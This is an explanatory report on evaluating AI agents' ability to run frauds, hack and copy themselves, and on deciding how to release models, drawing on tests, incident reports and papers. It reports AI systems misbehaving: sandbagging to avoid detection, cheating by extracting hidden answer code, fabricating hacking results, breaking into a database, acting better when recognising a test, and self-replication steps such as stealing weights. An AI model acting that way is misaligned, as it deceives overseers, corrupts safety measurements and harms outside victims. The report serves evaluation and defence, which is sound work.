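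In Anthropic's simulated version of the Claude Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for its successors, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5. Anthropic attributes the drop to changes in training, and found that adding more safety exercises reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. AISI thinks part of the improvement in the later Opus 5.5 may come from the model detecting that it is being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes this disagreement.

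The failures that remain are also more serious when the agent is more capable. Haiku 4.5, a small model, sent the police a false tip. Mythos 5, a much stronger one, found an email provider that the Python library had not blocked, registered an account, published its package and broke into a database. An attack that takes over an agent is also more likely to succeed if the agent is strong, because a weak agent will often fail at the attacker's task too.

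The expected loss from an agent over a year is

*N* × *q* × *D*

where *N* is the number of jobs it does, *q* the share in which it does something harmful, and *D* the average damage when that happens. Suppose, with invented figures, that someone gives an agent 100 jobs a year, that it goes wrong in 1% of them, and that a spending cap keeps the average damage to $20. The expected loss is $20 a year. A new model goes wrong in only 0.2% of jobs, so the user gives it 500 jobs and removes the cap, and the average damage rises to $400. The expected loss is now $400 a year, from an agent that is five times more reliable. If the user had kept the cap, the loss would have stayed at $20, and the agent would have done five times as much work.

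## Testing the three skills together

A developer that runs all these tests will have separate results for planning, persuasion and online payments. A fraud needs all three in the same run, so the developer also has to know how the results combine. In the simplest case, the probabilities of success multiply. If an agent gets through the four stages of a job with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9, it finishes the job about 15% of the time. Raising the lowest probability to 0.8 increases that to about 58%.

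### Why separate scores can mislead

In that example, improving at one stage seems to turn a poor agent into a useful one, but only because the other three stages already work. If the agent had a 0.5 probability of success at each of those three, the same improvement would have raised its overall success rate from 2.5% to just 10%.

The order in which skills improve can therefore affect which one gets the credit. Suppose planning, personalisation and acting online all start at 0.2 and rise to 0.9 one at a time. The chance of success goes from 0.8% to 3.6%, then 16%, then 73%. Each improvement multiplies the success rate by 4.5, but the first adds less than three percentage points and the last adds 57. People watching the results would probably call whichever skill improved last the breakthrough.

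Tests of single stages also miss errors that pass from one stage to the next. An agent that researches the wrong person and then writes them a convincing email can pass the writing test even though it has failed the overall task. A test of the whole chain catches this, but if the agent keeps failing at the first stage, developers learn little about the later ones. They need both kinds of test, and some runs should start partway through, with the earlier stages already done correctly.

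In hacking tests, models can do well on individual tasks and still do badly on attacks that take many steps. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers models released up to October 2025. By then, the best models completed half of its apprentice-level tasks on average, and one had completed tasks that usually need ten years' experience. On a cyber range, a simulated network where an attack takes many steps, models increasingly reached the easiest of the first three goals but rarely reached the other two.

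That changed in 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute found that a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in three of ten. If the steps were independent and equally hard, a model would need to succeed at each one 98.4% of the time to complete the whole attack 60% of the time. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) mentions sceptics who point out that the two models perform about equally on several cyber benchmarks. Ten attempts per model are too few to prove the sceptics wrong, but Mythos Preview also completed a second simulated attack that no model had finished before.

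### Personalised phishing

In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) tested several stages of a fraud in one run. They recruited 101 people, mostly through universities, who expected targeted marketing emails. For each person in the AI groups, an agent searched the web for information, a model used it to write an email, and software sent the email and recorded whether the person clicked the link. Other participants received an ordinary scam email or one written by human experts.

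| Email | People who clicked | Human time per email | Estimated profit per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scam | 12% | 15 minutes | −$33.10 |
| Human experts | 54% | 30 minutes | −$31.10 |
| AI alone | 54% | 1 minute | $65.70 |
| AI with human corrections | 56% | 4 minutes 24 seconds | $7.40 |

The profit figures assume US wages and a mid-range estimate of the share of clicks that lead to a payment. With these assumptions, an expert's email brings in $1.73 on average and an AI email $1.72, so nearly all the difference in profit comes from labour. A person took about 34 minutes to research each target and write the email, while the AI did both for about four cents.

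The AI emails drew on each person's own projects and interests, but their click rate was the same as that of the single email about research opportunities that the experts sent to everyone in their group. Personalisation therefore did less than the headline result suggests, which fits the persuasion trials, where tailoring usually added little. However, each group had only about 25 people, so the true click rate for the AI emails could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 73%.

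The experts' single email also weakens the profit comparison. Heiding and colleagues counted half an hour of labour for each recipient, but if 25 people receive the same email, that works out to 72 seconds each. The experts would then make about $52 an hour, not far below the AI. The researchers argue that one email wouldn't suit a larger and more varied group, which is probably right, but they didn't test it.

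A bigger gap is that the experiment ended once people clicked. The researchers used a rate from legitimate marketing to estimate how many clicks lead to a payment, and left out the time needed to turn a click into money. If each click took ten minutes of human follow-up, the AI's hourly profit of $66 would become a loss of about $19. At the Russian wage they also considered, $5.47 an hour, the fraudster would still make about $10 an hour. The study is therefore good evidence that AI can take over the research and writing, but much weaker evidence that it can run a profitable fraud.

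Defenders can use the same models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 97% of 363 phishing emails and none of 18 legitimate ones. With so few legitimate emails tested, though, the model could still wrongly flag up to 15% of ordinary mail.

### Espionage and hacking

In September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) says the group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. The group's software ran several copies of Claude as agents. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved a few important steps, such as starting an attack and deciding which data to take. In one example, a person spent between two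 and ten minutes reviewing one to four hours of the model's work.

Planning and acting online mattered most in this campaign, and personalisation hardly mattered. The work left to people limits how far such a campaign can grow. If they have to do 10% to 20% of the work, the same staff can handle at most five to ten times as many operations, however fast the model becomes. The human operators also had to check Claude's results, because it often overstated them and sometimes made them up, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work.

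The report drew criticism for giving outsiders little to check. It names no victims and publishes no technical traces that other defenders could look for. The 80% to 90% figure is Anthropic's own estimate. The report also can't show how many organisations the group would have broken into without AI. The group had plenty of resources and relied mostly on standard open-source tools, so the campaign is better evidence that AI saves attackers labour than that it enables a new kind of attack.

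Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking. They gave the espionage group the highest possible risk score, although several low-risk accounts used more than its 30 techniques. They attribute the difference to the group's software, which linked the stages of an attack into one operation. This suggests that counting a model's abilities is a poor way to estimate risk. But the score partly reflects how much the model contributed, so a largely automated attack will score highly almost by definition.

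A later case better shows what AI can do for someone without a team. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a lone French-speaking operator who targeted 42 European political parties, media outlets and related organisations in the spring of 2026, and got into at least 14. Anthropic thinks campaigns like this would previously have needed a team. The operator still chose the targets and directed the agents.

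In most cases, people kept control of similar decisions, including how to make money from what they stole. Anthropic found that several of the most serious break-ins came from operations that a person directed at every step. More automation lets an attacker do more at once, but it doesn't determine how bad each attack is. These are the most notable cases that one company caught, so they can't show how often such attacks succeed.

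### Dating apps and fake news sites

The same report includes a case much closer to the simulated fraud. A Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps that claimed to have only human users. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 Claude-powered characters talked to at least 25,000 people, who had to buy credits to keep chatting. About a quarter of the profiles belonged to real people, whom the studio paid to make video calls and follow users on social media.

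The characters sent about 2.36 million messages in those two weeks. At 30 seconds per message, writing them would have taken nearly 250 full-time staff. The operation relied mostly on the model's ability to hold thousands of conversations in character. The model needed little planning, because the studio had set out a fixed sequence of conversational stages, and the apps handled the payments. The real people appeared live and persuaded users that the app was genuine, which the model couldn't do. The report gives no figure for the money users lost, so we can't tell from it whether the characters were more or less profitable than human scammers would have been.

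Automation achieved much less where an operation had to find its own audience. A French advertising agency used Claude to write at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages for some 70 fake news sites. It had over 250 fake accounts to comment on them, yet most of the articles that Anthropic found drew little visible response from real readers. The influence campaigns in the report that reached the most real people had state media to distribute their material.

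### Tests of running a business

In 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who now runs Microsoft AI, proposed testing an AI on a whole chain of tasks by giving it $100,000 to turn into $1 million. The AI would think of a product, plan the business, find a manufacturer and put the product on sale (Fortune, 2023). Analytics India Magazine quotes the instruction as allowing "a few months". Information Age reports that Suleyman wanted to find out whether an AI could make a meaningful difference in the world, whether or not it counted as intelligent. *Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn it into $1 million* (Agarwal, 2026) reports that he repeated the challenge in January 2026 and specified that the AI must make the money legally.

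Hackaday (2023) objected that most people would fail this test too. The test could still be useful, but a result means little unless we know how human sellers would do with the same money and ordinary software. An agent could also pass by luck. If it put the whole $100,000 on a single fair bet paying ten times the stake, it would pass one time in ten. One success would prove little, and repeating the test at $100,000 a time soon becomes expensive.

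Simulations are much cheaper to repeat than real-world tests. *Vending-Bench* (2025), by Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, has an agent run a simulated vending machine, ordering stock and setting prices. Each task is easy by itself, but the agents often got worse over long runs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet started with $500 and finished with about $2,200 on average, compared with about $840 for the one person who tried. In its worst run, however, it finished with less than $500. Neither the average alone nor separate tests of each task would show that failure.

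In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, Backlund and Petersson's company, tried the idea in a real office with Project Vend. Claude chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers, while people did the physical work. The shop lost money in its first month. Claude turned down $100 for drinks that cost about $15, and let staff talk it into discounts that an ordinary vending machine with fixed prices would not have given. Newer models did better in a later phase, helped by better tools and by procedures that made the agent check costs before quoting a price, but staff could still persuade it to agree to bad deals.

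A persuasion score would miss this weakness, because the customers were influencing the agent. A fraudster's agent might have the same problem if a suspicious victim questioned it.

The newer tests make the business harder to run. Vending-Bench 2 lasts a simulated year, and in one version several agents compete. *AutoVend* (2026) lists others that simulate a supermarket, an online shop or up to four shops sharing a warehouse. *CEO-Bench* (2026) also tests long-term management. *AutoVend* points out that an agent's final balance reveals little about why it did well. Some newer tests therefore trace profits and losses to particular decisions, which helps separate a good plan from a lucky one.

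### Copying itself without a user

An agent working without human direction would have to complete every stage itself. *RepliBench*, from the UK AI Security Institute, tests the abilities a model would need to spread copies of itself. Its 86 tasks cover obtaining money and computing power, stealing the model's weights, installing them on another computer, and keeping the copy running. The five models in the original study could rent cloud computers and copy weights protected by simple security, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to set up agents that would keep running.

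In its trends report, the UK AI Security Institute said that the best models' success rate on 11 of the 20 groups of tasks rose from under 5% in early 2023 to over 60% by summer 2025. Models did best at simplified versions of the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, and worst at installing and maintaining the copy. This unevenness can lower the chance of completing the chain even if the average success rate stays the same. Four stages at 60% each give a 13% chance, while stages at 95%, 95%, 45% and 5% give a 2% chance.

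The UK AI Security Institute concludes from these tests that a model probably can't replicate by itself if it can't do every part of the task, but that passing the test for each part doesn't prove it can do the whole task.

Live in the Future discusses a more recent experiment, from May 2026, that combined several stages. Agents broke into computers, installed a model and started a working copy. The success rate ranged from 6% for an older model to 81% for Claude Opus 4.6. The computers had deliberate weaknesses, and critics say that companies give much better protection to real machines that have expensive processors. People also set up the experiment and told the agents what to do.

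Computer worms have copied themselves between machines since the 1980s without AI. An agent that spreads this way can adapt its attack to each new machine, unlike a simple worm, but it needs far more computing power. Spreading this way relies mainly on planning and acting online. Personalisation would help only if the agent had to deceive someone, for example to get past an identity check.

### Whether the skills multiply

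None of these studies changed the three skills one at a time, so none directly tests whether their effects multiply. The timings in the phishing study come closest. Research took 23 minutes 27 seconds per target by hand, and writing took 10 minutes 10 seconds. Automating only the writing would let one person reach 1.4 times as many targets an hour, and automating only the research 3.3 times as many. Multiplying those gains gives 4.7, but automating both, with a person spending 2 minutes 41 seconds on checks and corrections, would let them reach 12.5 times as many. The combined gain is larger because automating only one step still leaves a person doing the other by hand.

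Multiplying the success rates of each stage gives the overall success rate only if nobody can step in at a weak stage. The dating apps had no AI that could hold a live video call, so the studio hired people to do it. A low score at one stage is therefore more reassuring when an agent acts alone than when it works for a criminal.

Guru and colleagues note that traditional risk formulas multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero for any of them means no risk. Their own score adds its components, so that someone who has built working malware but has no known victims still gets attention. Adding is a sensible way to decide whom to investigate, but it isn't evidence that the skills' effects simply add up.

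The evidence for large savings in labour is fairly strong, at least for research, writing and hacking. The evidence that combining the three skills increases harm by a similar amount is much weaker, because once labour is no longer the limit, readers, human approvals and the work of turning a click into money can each become one. Lone operators probably gain more than groups that already have staff. Of the three skills, deeper personalisation has the least evidence that it increases success, although conversations that cost little to run clearly helped the dating apps grow.

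A developer could test the combination by running the simulated fraud in eight versions, with either the agent or a skilled person handling each of the three skills. Comparing success rates would take many volunteers: nearly 1,300 per version to tell a 25% rate from a 30% one, by the formula used for the persuasion tests. Differences in how much human time each version takes are likely to be much larger and easier to detect. If the version with the agent in all three roles still needs 20 minutes of human help per target, the agent is below the threshold in the worked example, which allows 15 minutes, and the developer can see from the records which stage took up the time.

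## Checking that a test score can be trusted

A developer could wrongly conclude that its agent is below the fraud threshold if the test didn't draw out the model's best performance, or that it is above the threshold if the score reflected something other than the ability being tested. Elicitation is the effort testers put into getting a model's best performance. It includes better prompts and tools, a larger computing budget and further training.

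### Scores that are too low

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a simple scaffold to measure the length of hacking tasks that models can complete. This lets it compare models on equal terms, which is useful for tracking progress, but AISI acknowledges that it understates what the models could do with a stronger scaffold. A developer that wants to rule out a dangerous ability needs a scaffold as good as one a serious criminal could build.

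Small changes to a scaffold can change a model's score. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, let six models submit an answer, reason further and submit another. When each model's best answer was counted, scores rose by 10.4 percentage points on TerminalBench, a set of command-line jobs, and by 17.3 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard questions from many academic fields. On the exam, the gain was 25.2 points when the scaffold gave feedback on whether each answer was right, and 9.3 when it didn't. A fraudster's agent would get this kind of feedback from whether a payment arrived, so a test of it should also allow repeated attempts.

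A small computing budget has a similar effect. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that leading models' 80% time horizon on its hacking tasks was about two hours when each run could use 2.5 million tokens, and about 14 hours with 50 million. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a token cap cuts off the longest ones first.

Models also seemed to improve faster at the larger budget, where the trend over the past year was about 60% steeper. AISI had earlier estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months at the smaller budget. If that trend would also be 60% steeper at the larger budget, a developer that tests every six months should lower the alert line for a 40-hour threshold from 16.5 hours to just under 10 hours.

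If a score is still rising when the tokens run out, it is only a lower limit on the model's ability. But more tokens don't always help. McFadyen and colleagues nearly doubled the usual maximum token budget on SWE-Bench Pro, a coding test, and the score rose by 0.3 points. A developer can therefore run a test at several budgets and stop once the score levels off. A poor scaffold can also make a score level off, so this check doesn't replace improving the scaffold.

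Refusals are easy to mistake for failures. If an agent refuses to attempt 18 of 20 simulated frauds and fails the other two, the developer has tested its ability only twice. Developers can count refusals separately and give testers a version that refuses less. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI supplied both the final model and a "railfree" version, presumably one with fewer safeguards. For an open-weight model, the version that refuses less matters more, since anyone can train the refusals away.

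A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes one possible case. Instead of a near-perfect submission that it had obviously got by cheating, the model handed in a less suspicious one, and its written reasoning mentioned avoiding detection. This is only weak evidence that the model hid an ability, because the better score was dishonest, but it is stronger evidence that a model can choose its score with its examiners in mind.

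METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes a check of GPT-5 for sandbagging, or strategic underperformance. Another model read GPT-5's reasoning, and OpenAI answered a checklist meant to establish that the measurements weren't misleading. METR concluded that sandbagging was unlikely. A model that sandbags without writing down its reasons could pass the check of its reasoning, so testers should also look closely at any agent that fails easy tasks but passes harder ones of the same kind, or whose score jumps after a little practice.

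### Scores that are too high

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 coding problems from public software projects. The model reads a description of a bug and writes a fix, which a program then tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February.

One reason was contamination, meaning that a model had seen the test items in training. OpenAI noticed it when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that should have been almost impossible. One fix had to include a setting that the problem's description never clearly asked for, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from the software's release notes. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question models from three companies about each problem, and all of them could reproduce some of the original fixes or descriptions. Gemini 3 Flash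 could recite a problem's description and fix from its reference number alone.

The other reason was faulty grading. OpenAI had engineers review 138 problems that an earlier model often failed, and 82 of them (59.4%) had serious flaws. Some of the grading programs required a particular function name that the description didn't mention, so they rejected fixes that worked. The 82 flawed problems make up 16.4% of the whole test, so a model with no memory of the answers could hardly score above about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%. Because faulty grading lowered scores and contamination raised them, nobody could work out a model's real ability from the total.

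OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, then withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's problems are broken too. The best models had reached 80.3% on it, so even if they solved every sound problem, about ten points of that score must have come from broken ones. Some of the broken problems had grading programs that didn't check part of the requested feature, so an incomplete fix could pass. The lesson is to write test items privately and have people inspect a sample of both passes and failures.

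Cheating can distort a score even more. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in its standard scaffold. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the model's 50% time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
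| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

If a developer applied the limits from the fraud example to these software tasks, the first result would be just below the 12.6-hour alert line and the others would be far above the 40-hour threshold. METR usually counts cheating as failure, which scores the agent too low if it could have done the task honestly. The best remedy is to close the loophole and run the task again.

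METR considered none of the three figures robust. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on other scores OpenAI had shared, and concluded that the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post and could have blocked conclusions that depended on private information. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but that the public shouldn't treat such an arrangement as formal oversight.

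Even a pass achieved without cheating can mislead if the test leaves out some of the demands of real work. In 2025, METR ran an agent on a small set of real software tasks. The agent's code often passed all the automatic tests but very rarely passed human review. A developer can estimate this gap by having people review some of the successful runs as they would a colleague's work.

### What a run of failures proves

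Suppose an agent fails all 20 of its simulated frauds. If its true success rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)²⁰. Setting that equal to 0.05 gives the highest success rate that the result leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 14%

The number of failures in a row needed to rule out a given rate is

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*)

For a rate of 1%, this gives 298.1, so the developer needs 299 runs. With 20 or more runs, three divided by the number of runs approximates the limit well. In the fraud example, an agent that completed every case would bring the group $24 million a year, so each limit can also be expressed in dollars.

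| Runs without a success | Highest plausible success rate | Group's yearly take at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | $10.8 million |
| 20 | 14% | $3.3 million |
| 59 | 5% | $1.2 million |
| 299 | 1% | $240,000 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | $24,000 |

The threshold in the example was completing half of the frauds, and five failures in a row rule that out. But 20 failures are still consistent with an agent that earns the group 22 times the $150,000 it makes today. Failing every attempt can therefore be good evidence that a model is below a threshold without being good evidence that it is harmless. If one run succeeds, ruling out a 1% success rate takes 473 runs.

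The formula also assumes that the runs are independent. If the 20 runs are four attempts at each of five frauds, and every attempt at a fraud ends the same way, the developer has only five independent results and can rule out only success rates above 45%. The agent that refused 18 times and failed twice made only two attempts, so its success rate when it cooperates could be as high as 78%. The calculation accounts only for chance, so even 299 failures in a poor scaffold don't show that the agent would fail in a good one.

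### Models that recognise a test

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models transcripts from tests and from real use, and asked questions designed to reveal which they thought were tests. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

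These figures depend on the questions asked and the source of the transcripts. A set of questions that worked well on one model could do little better than chance on another, so the researchers chose up to five for each model. Every model judged the transcripts from Claude Opus 4.5 to be the most like real use. A model that can spot a test when asked might not consider the possibility otherwise, and it could also lie about what it has noticed.

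METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that AI systems usually know when someone is testing them, and that they behave better when they do. To illustrate the effect with invented numbers, suppose an agent breaks its instructions in 10% of the jobs it takes to be real and 1% of those it takes to be tests. If it recognises 85% of tests, the developer will measure a rate of about 2.4%, which is about a quarter of the rate in real jobs.

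A model can also behave worse when it recognises a test, if it assumes that nothing in a simulation can do harm. In Anthropic's hacking incidents of 2026, Claude was too ready to treat the real internet as a simulation. Test awareness can therefore bias a safety score in either direction. It matters less for ability scores, unless the model deliberately underperforms.

The simplest way to measure the effect is to read the model's reasoning and compare the runs where it mentions a test with those where it doesn't. Li and colleagues report that the rate of such remarks from Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training. The comparison is imperfect because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, and scenarios that look artificial may differ from the others in other ways.

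A better experiment keeps the scenario the same and uses steering, which adjusts the model's internal activity so that it treats the situation as more or less like a test. Li and colleagues cite several studies that found steering changed behaviour relevant to safety. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) tried steering on open-weight models and found that what a model represents internally can differ from what it writes. Steering requires access to the model's internals, so outside testers usually can't use it on a hosted model.

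Testers can also make the test harder for the model to recognise as a test. Researchers at OpenAI do this by taking a real conversation, deleting the model's last reply and having the new model write another. METR is considering highly realistic simulations but doesn't know whether they will be feasible. It may also explore how companies could track bad behaviour in real use, which would avoid the need for a realistic test but would detect the behaviour only after release.

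### The cost of a hard enough test

A test is saturated when the best models can do nearly all of it, and it then can't show that a model is below a threshold. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that METR could say only that the 50% horizon of an early Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) quotes METR's Joel Becker as saying that adding or removing one task could have moved the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 to about eight or 20 hours. A low computing budget can hide saturation. AISI found that without the 2.5-million-token cap, models succeeded too often for it to calculate a horizon.

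Harder tasks are expensive to add because people have to be timed doing them first. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that timing one person on one 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. At that rate, timing two people on each of 30 such tasks would cost $480,000, not including the cost of writing the tasks. Lee also doubts that METR could easily find experienced programmers willing to take on weeks-long tasks.

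Running the agent costs money too. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) expects an agent to use billions of tokens on work that takes a person a week. At an invented price of $1 per million tokens, a billion-token run costs $1,000, so 20 runs cost $20,000 and the 299 needed to rule out a 1% success rate cost $299,000. A large developer can pay that, but many universities and small evaluators can't. This leaves the most informative tests to the companies with an interest in the result. AISI's free tool, optstop, reduces waste by running more tests where a result is uncertain and stopping where it is precise enough, but ruling out a rare success is still expensive.

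### Testing without the live internet

An agent that acts online is hard to test safely because its mistakes can affect people who never agreed to take part. Because Claude took unintended actions on US government websites, Anthropic briefed the White House, notified each agency involved and, in October 2026, cut off its internal evaluations from the live internet.

Instead of using live sites, testers can build a closed replica with copied websites and simulated people, which protects outsiders and lets them repeat a run exactly. But a replica lacks the obstacles of live sites, and a model may find it easier to recognise as a test. It can also fail to contain the model. When Anthropic searched its recent internal tests, it found that models had exploited several set-up faults in its closed environments, though none led to a break-in outside.

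Developers could use harmless jobs to measure part of the gap between an agent's performance on copied websites and on live ones. For example, they could have it look up the same 100 prices on both, while software blocks it from logging in or submitting anything. If it finds 95 on the copies and 70 on the live sites, its scores for harder jobs on copied sites are probably also higher than it would get on live ones. This wouldn't show how often real banks would stop a payment, which testers could study only with the banks' cooperation.

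### A checklist for published claims

1. Find the threshold's exact wording, and check that the developer published it before the test.
2. Check that testers used the model being released, with tools and a scaffold at least as good as its users could have.
3. If the claim is that the model falls short, look for scores at several computing budgets. A score that is still rising is a lower limit.
4. Look for the number of refusals and for a check on deliberate underperformance.
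5. If there were no successes, divide three by the number of independent runs, and ask whether a success rate that high would be acceptable.
6. If the claim is that the model has crossed the line, check that the test items were private and that people read the successful runs. The result should hold when cheating counts as failure.
7. Make sure that some tasks were still too hard for the model.
8. Compare the test with real use, including whether the model recognised it as a test and whether it ran on live websites.
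9. Find out who ran the test, who paid for it, and who could have stopped them from publishing.

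## Deciding whether to release a model widely

A developer whose test results pass this checklist still has to choose how to release the model. It can host the model as a service, publish the weights, do both, or hold the model back. The choice affects the three skills differently, because a host can keep control of only some parts of an agent.

### What a host can hold back

Much of an agent's planning ability comes from the model's weights, while its memory, accounts and tools come mostly from the scaffold. It seems to follow that a hosted service can offer a strong planner without memory or payment tools, but a developer that publishes weights must assume that users will add them.

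The evidence supports the claim about planning fairly well. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while GLM-5.2, an earlier open-weight model, reached step 11. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* also found that Kimi K3 kept track of long attacks and recovered from failed approaches more reliably than the open models Irregular had tested before. Better scaffolds also help, but anyone who downloads a model can also download a scaffold such as OpenClaw.

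| Skill | Mostly in the weights | Added by the scaffold or user | What a host can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Choosing steps, recovering from errors | Notes, subgoals, restarts | Limit long runs, watch for attacks |
| Personalisation | Guessing traits, tailoring a message | Stored memory, files on targets | Switch off its own memory feature, detect bulk profiling |
| Acting online | Reading pages, choosing what to click | Log-ins, bank cards, a browser | Require approval for payments in its own app, ban accounts |

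The claim about hosts is weaker. A company can leave memory out of its own app, but many companies also sell access to their hosted models through an application programming interface (API), and those customers can build whatever scaffold they like. The espionage group that Anthropic caught in 2025, for example, wrote its own software around hosted copies of Claude.

The main advantage of hosting a model, rather than publishing its weights, is that the company can see what people are doing with it and stop them. Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, reports that on 8 December Anthropic announced that no customer would be able to use Claude to help break encryption. In June, the US government had ordered the company to bar foreign nationals from using Mythos. Neither restriction could have been enforced if the models' weights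 had been published. Such restrictions are also why some customers prefer models whose weights they can download and keep.

### Comparing a model with what people already have

Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing models and tools. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues set out a way to assess it in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). The assessor names a threat, describes the risk and defences that exist without the open model, looks for evidence that the model adds to the risk, asks how easily people could defend against the added risk, and states the assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues found that the research available at the time was not good enough to establish the marginal risk of open models for most kinds of misuse.

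A developer could turn this into a release procedure as follows.

1. Choose the comparison. For an open-weight release, it should be the best open-weight models and ordinary tools. Hosted models count for less, because their developers can monitor or withdraw them.
2. Test the model as a hostile user would run it, without the service's filters and after fine-tuning, which means further training, to remove refusals and improve the harmful skill. Do the same to the comparison models.
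3. Check whether others already offer the same ability, and at what price.
4. Estimate the benefits against the same comparison. Someone who already runs a good open model gains only the improvement.
5. Decide on the form of release, and record which results would have changed the decision.

The fraud example shows why the first two steps matter. The group has 6,000 hours a year, and each completed case brings in $1,000 on average. Suppose the best existing open model already cuts the human work to ten hours per target, so the group can take $600,000 a year. After hostile fine-tuning, the new model cuts the work to five hours, and the group can take $1.2 million. The marginal risk is $600,000 a year per group. Testing the new model only as released would miss this risk, because the unmodified model refuses so often that the group would need 20 hours per target and would take only $300,000.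 Using the $150,000 that the group could make without any AI as the baseline would overstate the marginal risk by 75%.

The harm from releasing a model also depends on how soon a rival would publish an equally able one anyway. If the rival would do so five months later, the release brings the harm forward by five months, which costs victims about $250,000 per group. This is a good argument for release when many developers have similarly capable models, but it assumes that the release doesn't speed up rivals and that they aren't using the same argument.

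### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, in August 2025, it trained its own model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes this method, called malicious fine-tuning. For biology, OpenAI collected tasks related to creating threats and used reinforcement learning to train the model on them, with access to a web browser. For hacking, it trained the model to write and run code in capture-the-flag challenges, in which a competitor breaks into a deliberately weak system to find a hidden piece of text.

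According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company wanted to know whether attackers could fine-tune the larger model until it reached the "High" level in OpenAI's own framework, for biological and chemical risk or for hacking. It also wanted to know whether publishing the model would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

The fine-tuned version of gpt-oss-120b scored below o3, a hosted OpenAI model that was below the High level. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the testing and concluded that gpt-oss-120b had not reached that level in biology or cybersecurity. OpenAI also ran its biology tests on other open models. On most of the tests, at least one of these models already scored as well as gpt-oss-120b, or nearly so. Wallace and colleagues accept that the release may have slightly increased the biological abilities of open models.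 They say the results contributed to the decision to publish the weights. OpenAI did not release the fine-tuned versions.

The study is a good example for other developers because it tests the model against a fixed level, "High", that doesn't change when a rival releases something, and compares it with other open models to measure marginal risk. OpenAI also used its own training methods, which few criminals could match, so its simulated attacker was stronger than most real ones.

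The result depends on OpenAI having judged o3 correctly, since a mistake there would carry over to gpt-oss. It also covers only what a skilled attacker could do in August 2025. People who downloaded the weights can keep them and apply later scaffolds, larger computing budgets and better training methods. A developer can allow for some of this by requiring a wide margin below the threshold, though nobody knows how wide it should be.

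The study's main limit for the three skills is that it measured marginal risk only for biology and didn't test fraud or persuasion. A similar study of fraud could train a model on long conversations with simulated victims, rewarding it for each payment they make, then test the fine-tuned model with volunteers in the closed fraud test. That would be more expensive than a hacking test because it needs human participants.

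### DeepSeek's three tiers

The Chinese developer DeepSeek hosts its models and lets people download the weights. On 3 December 2026 it published a policy that requires separate approval for each form of release. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), the company assigns each new model to one of three tiers by comparing it with existing models.

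| Tier | Level in a given risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The usual safety checks |
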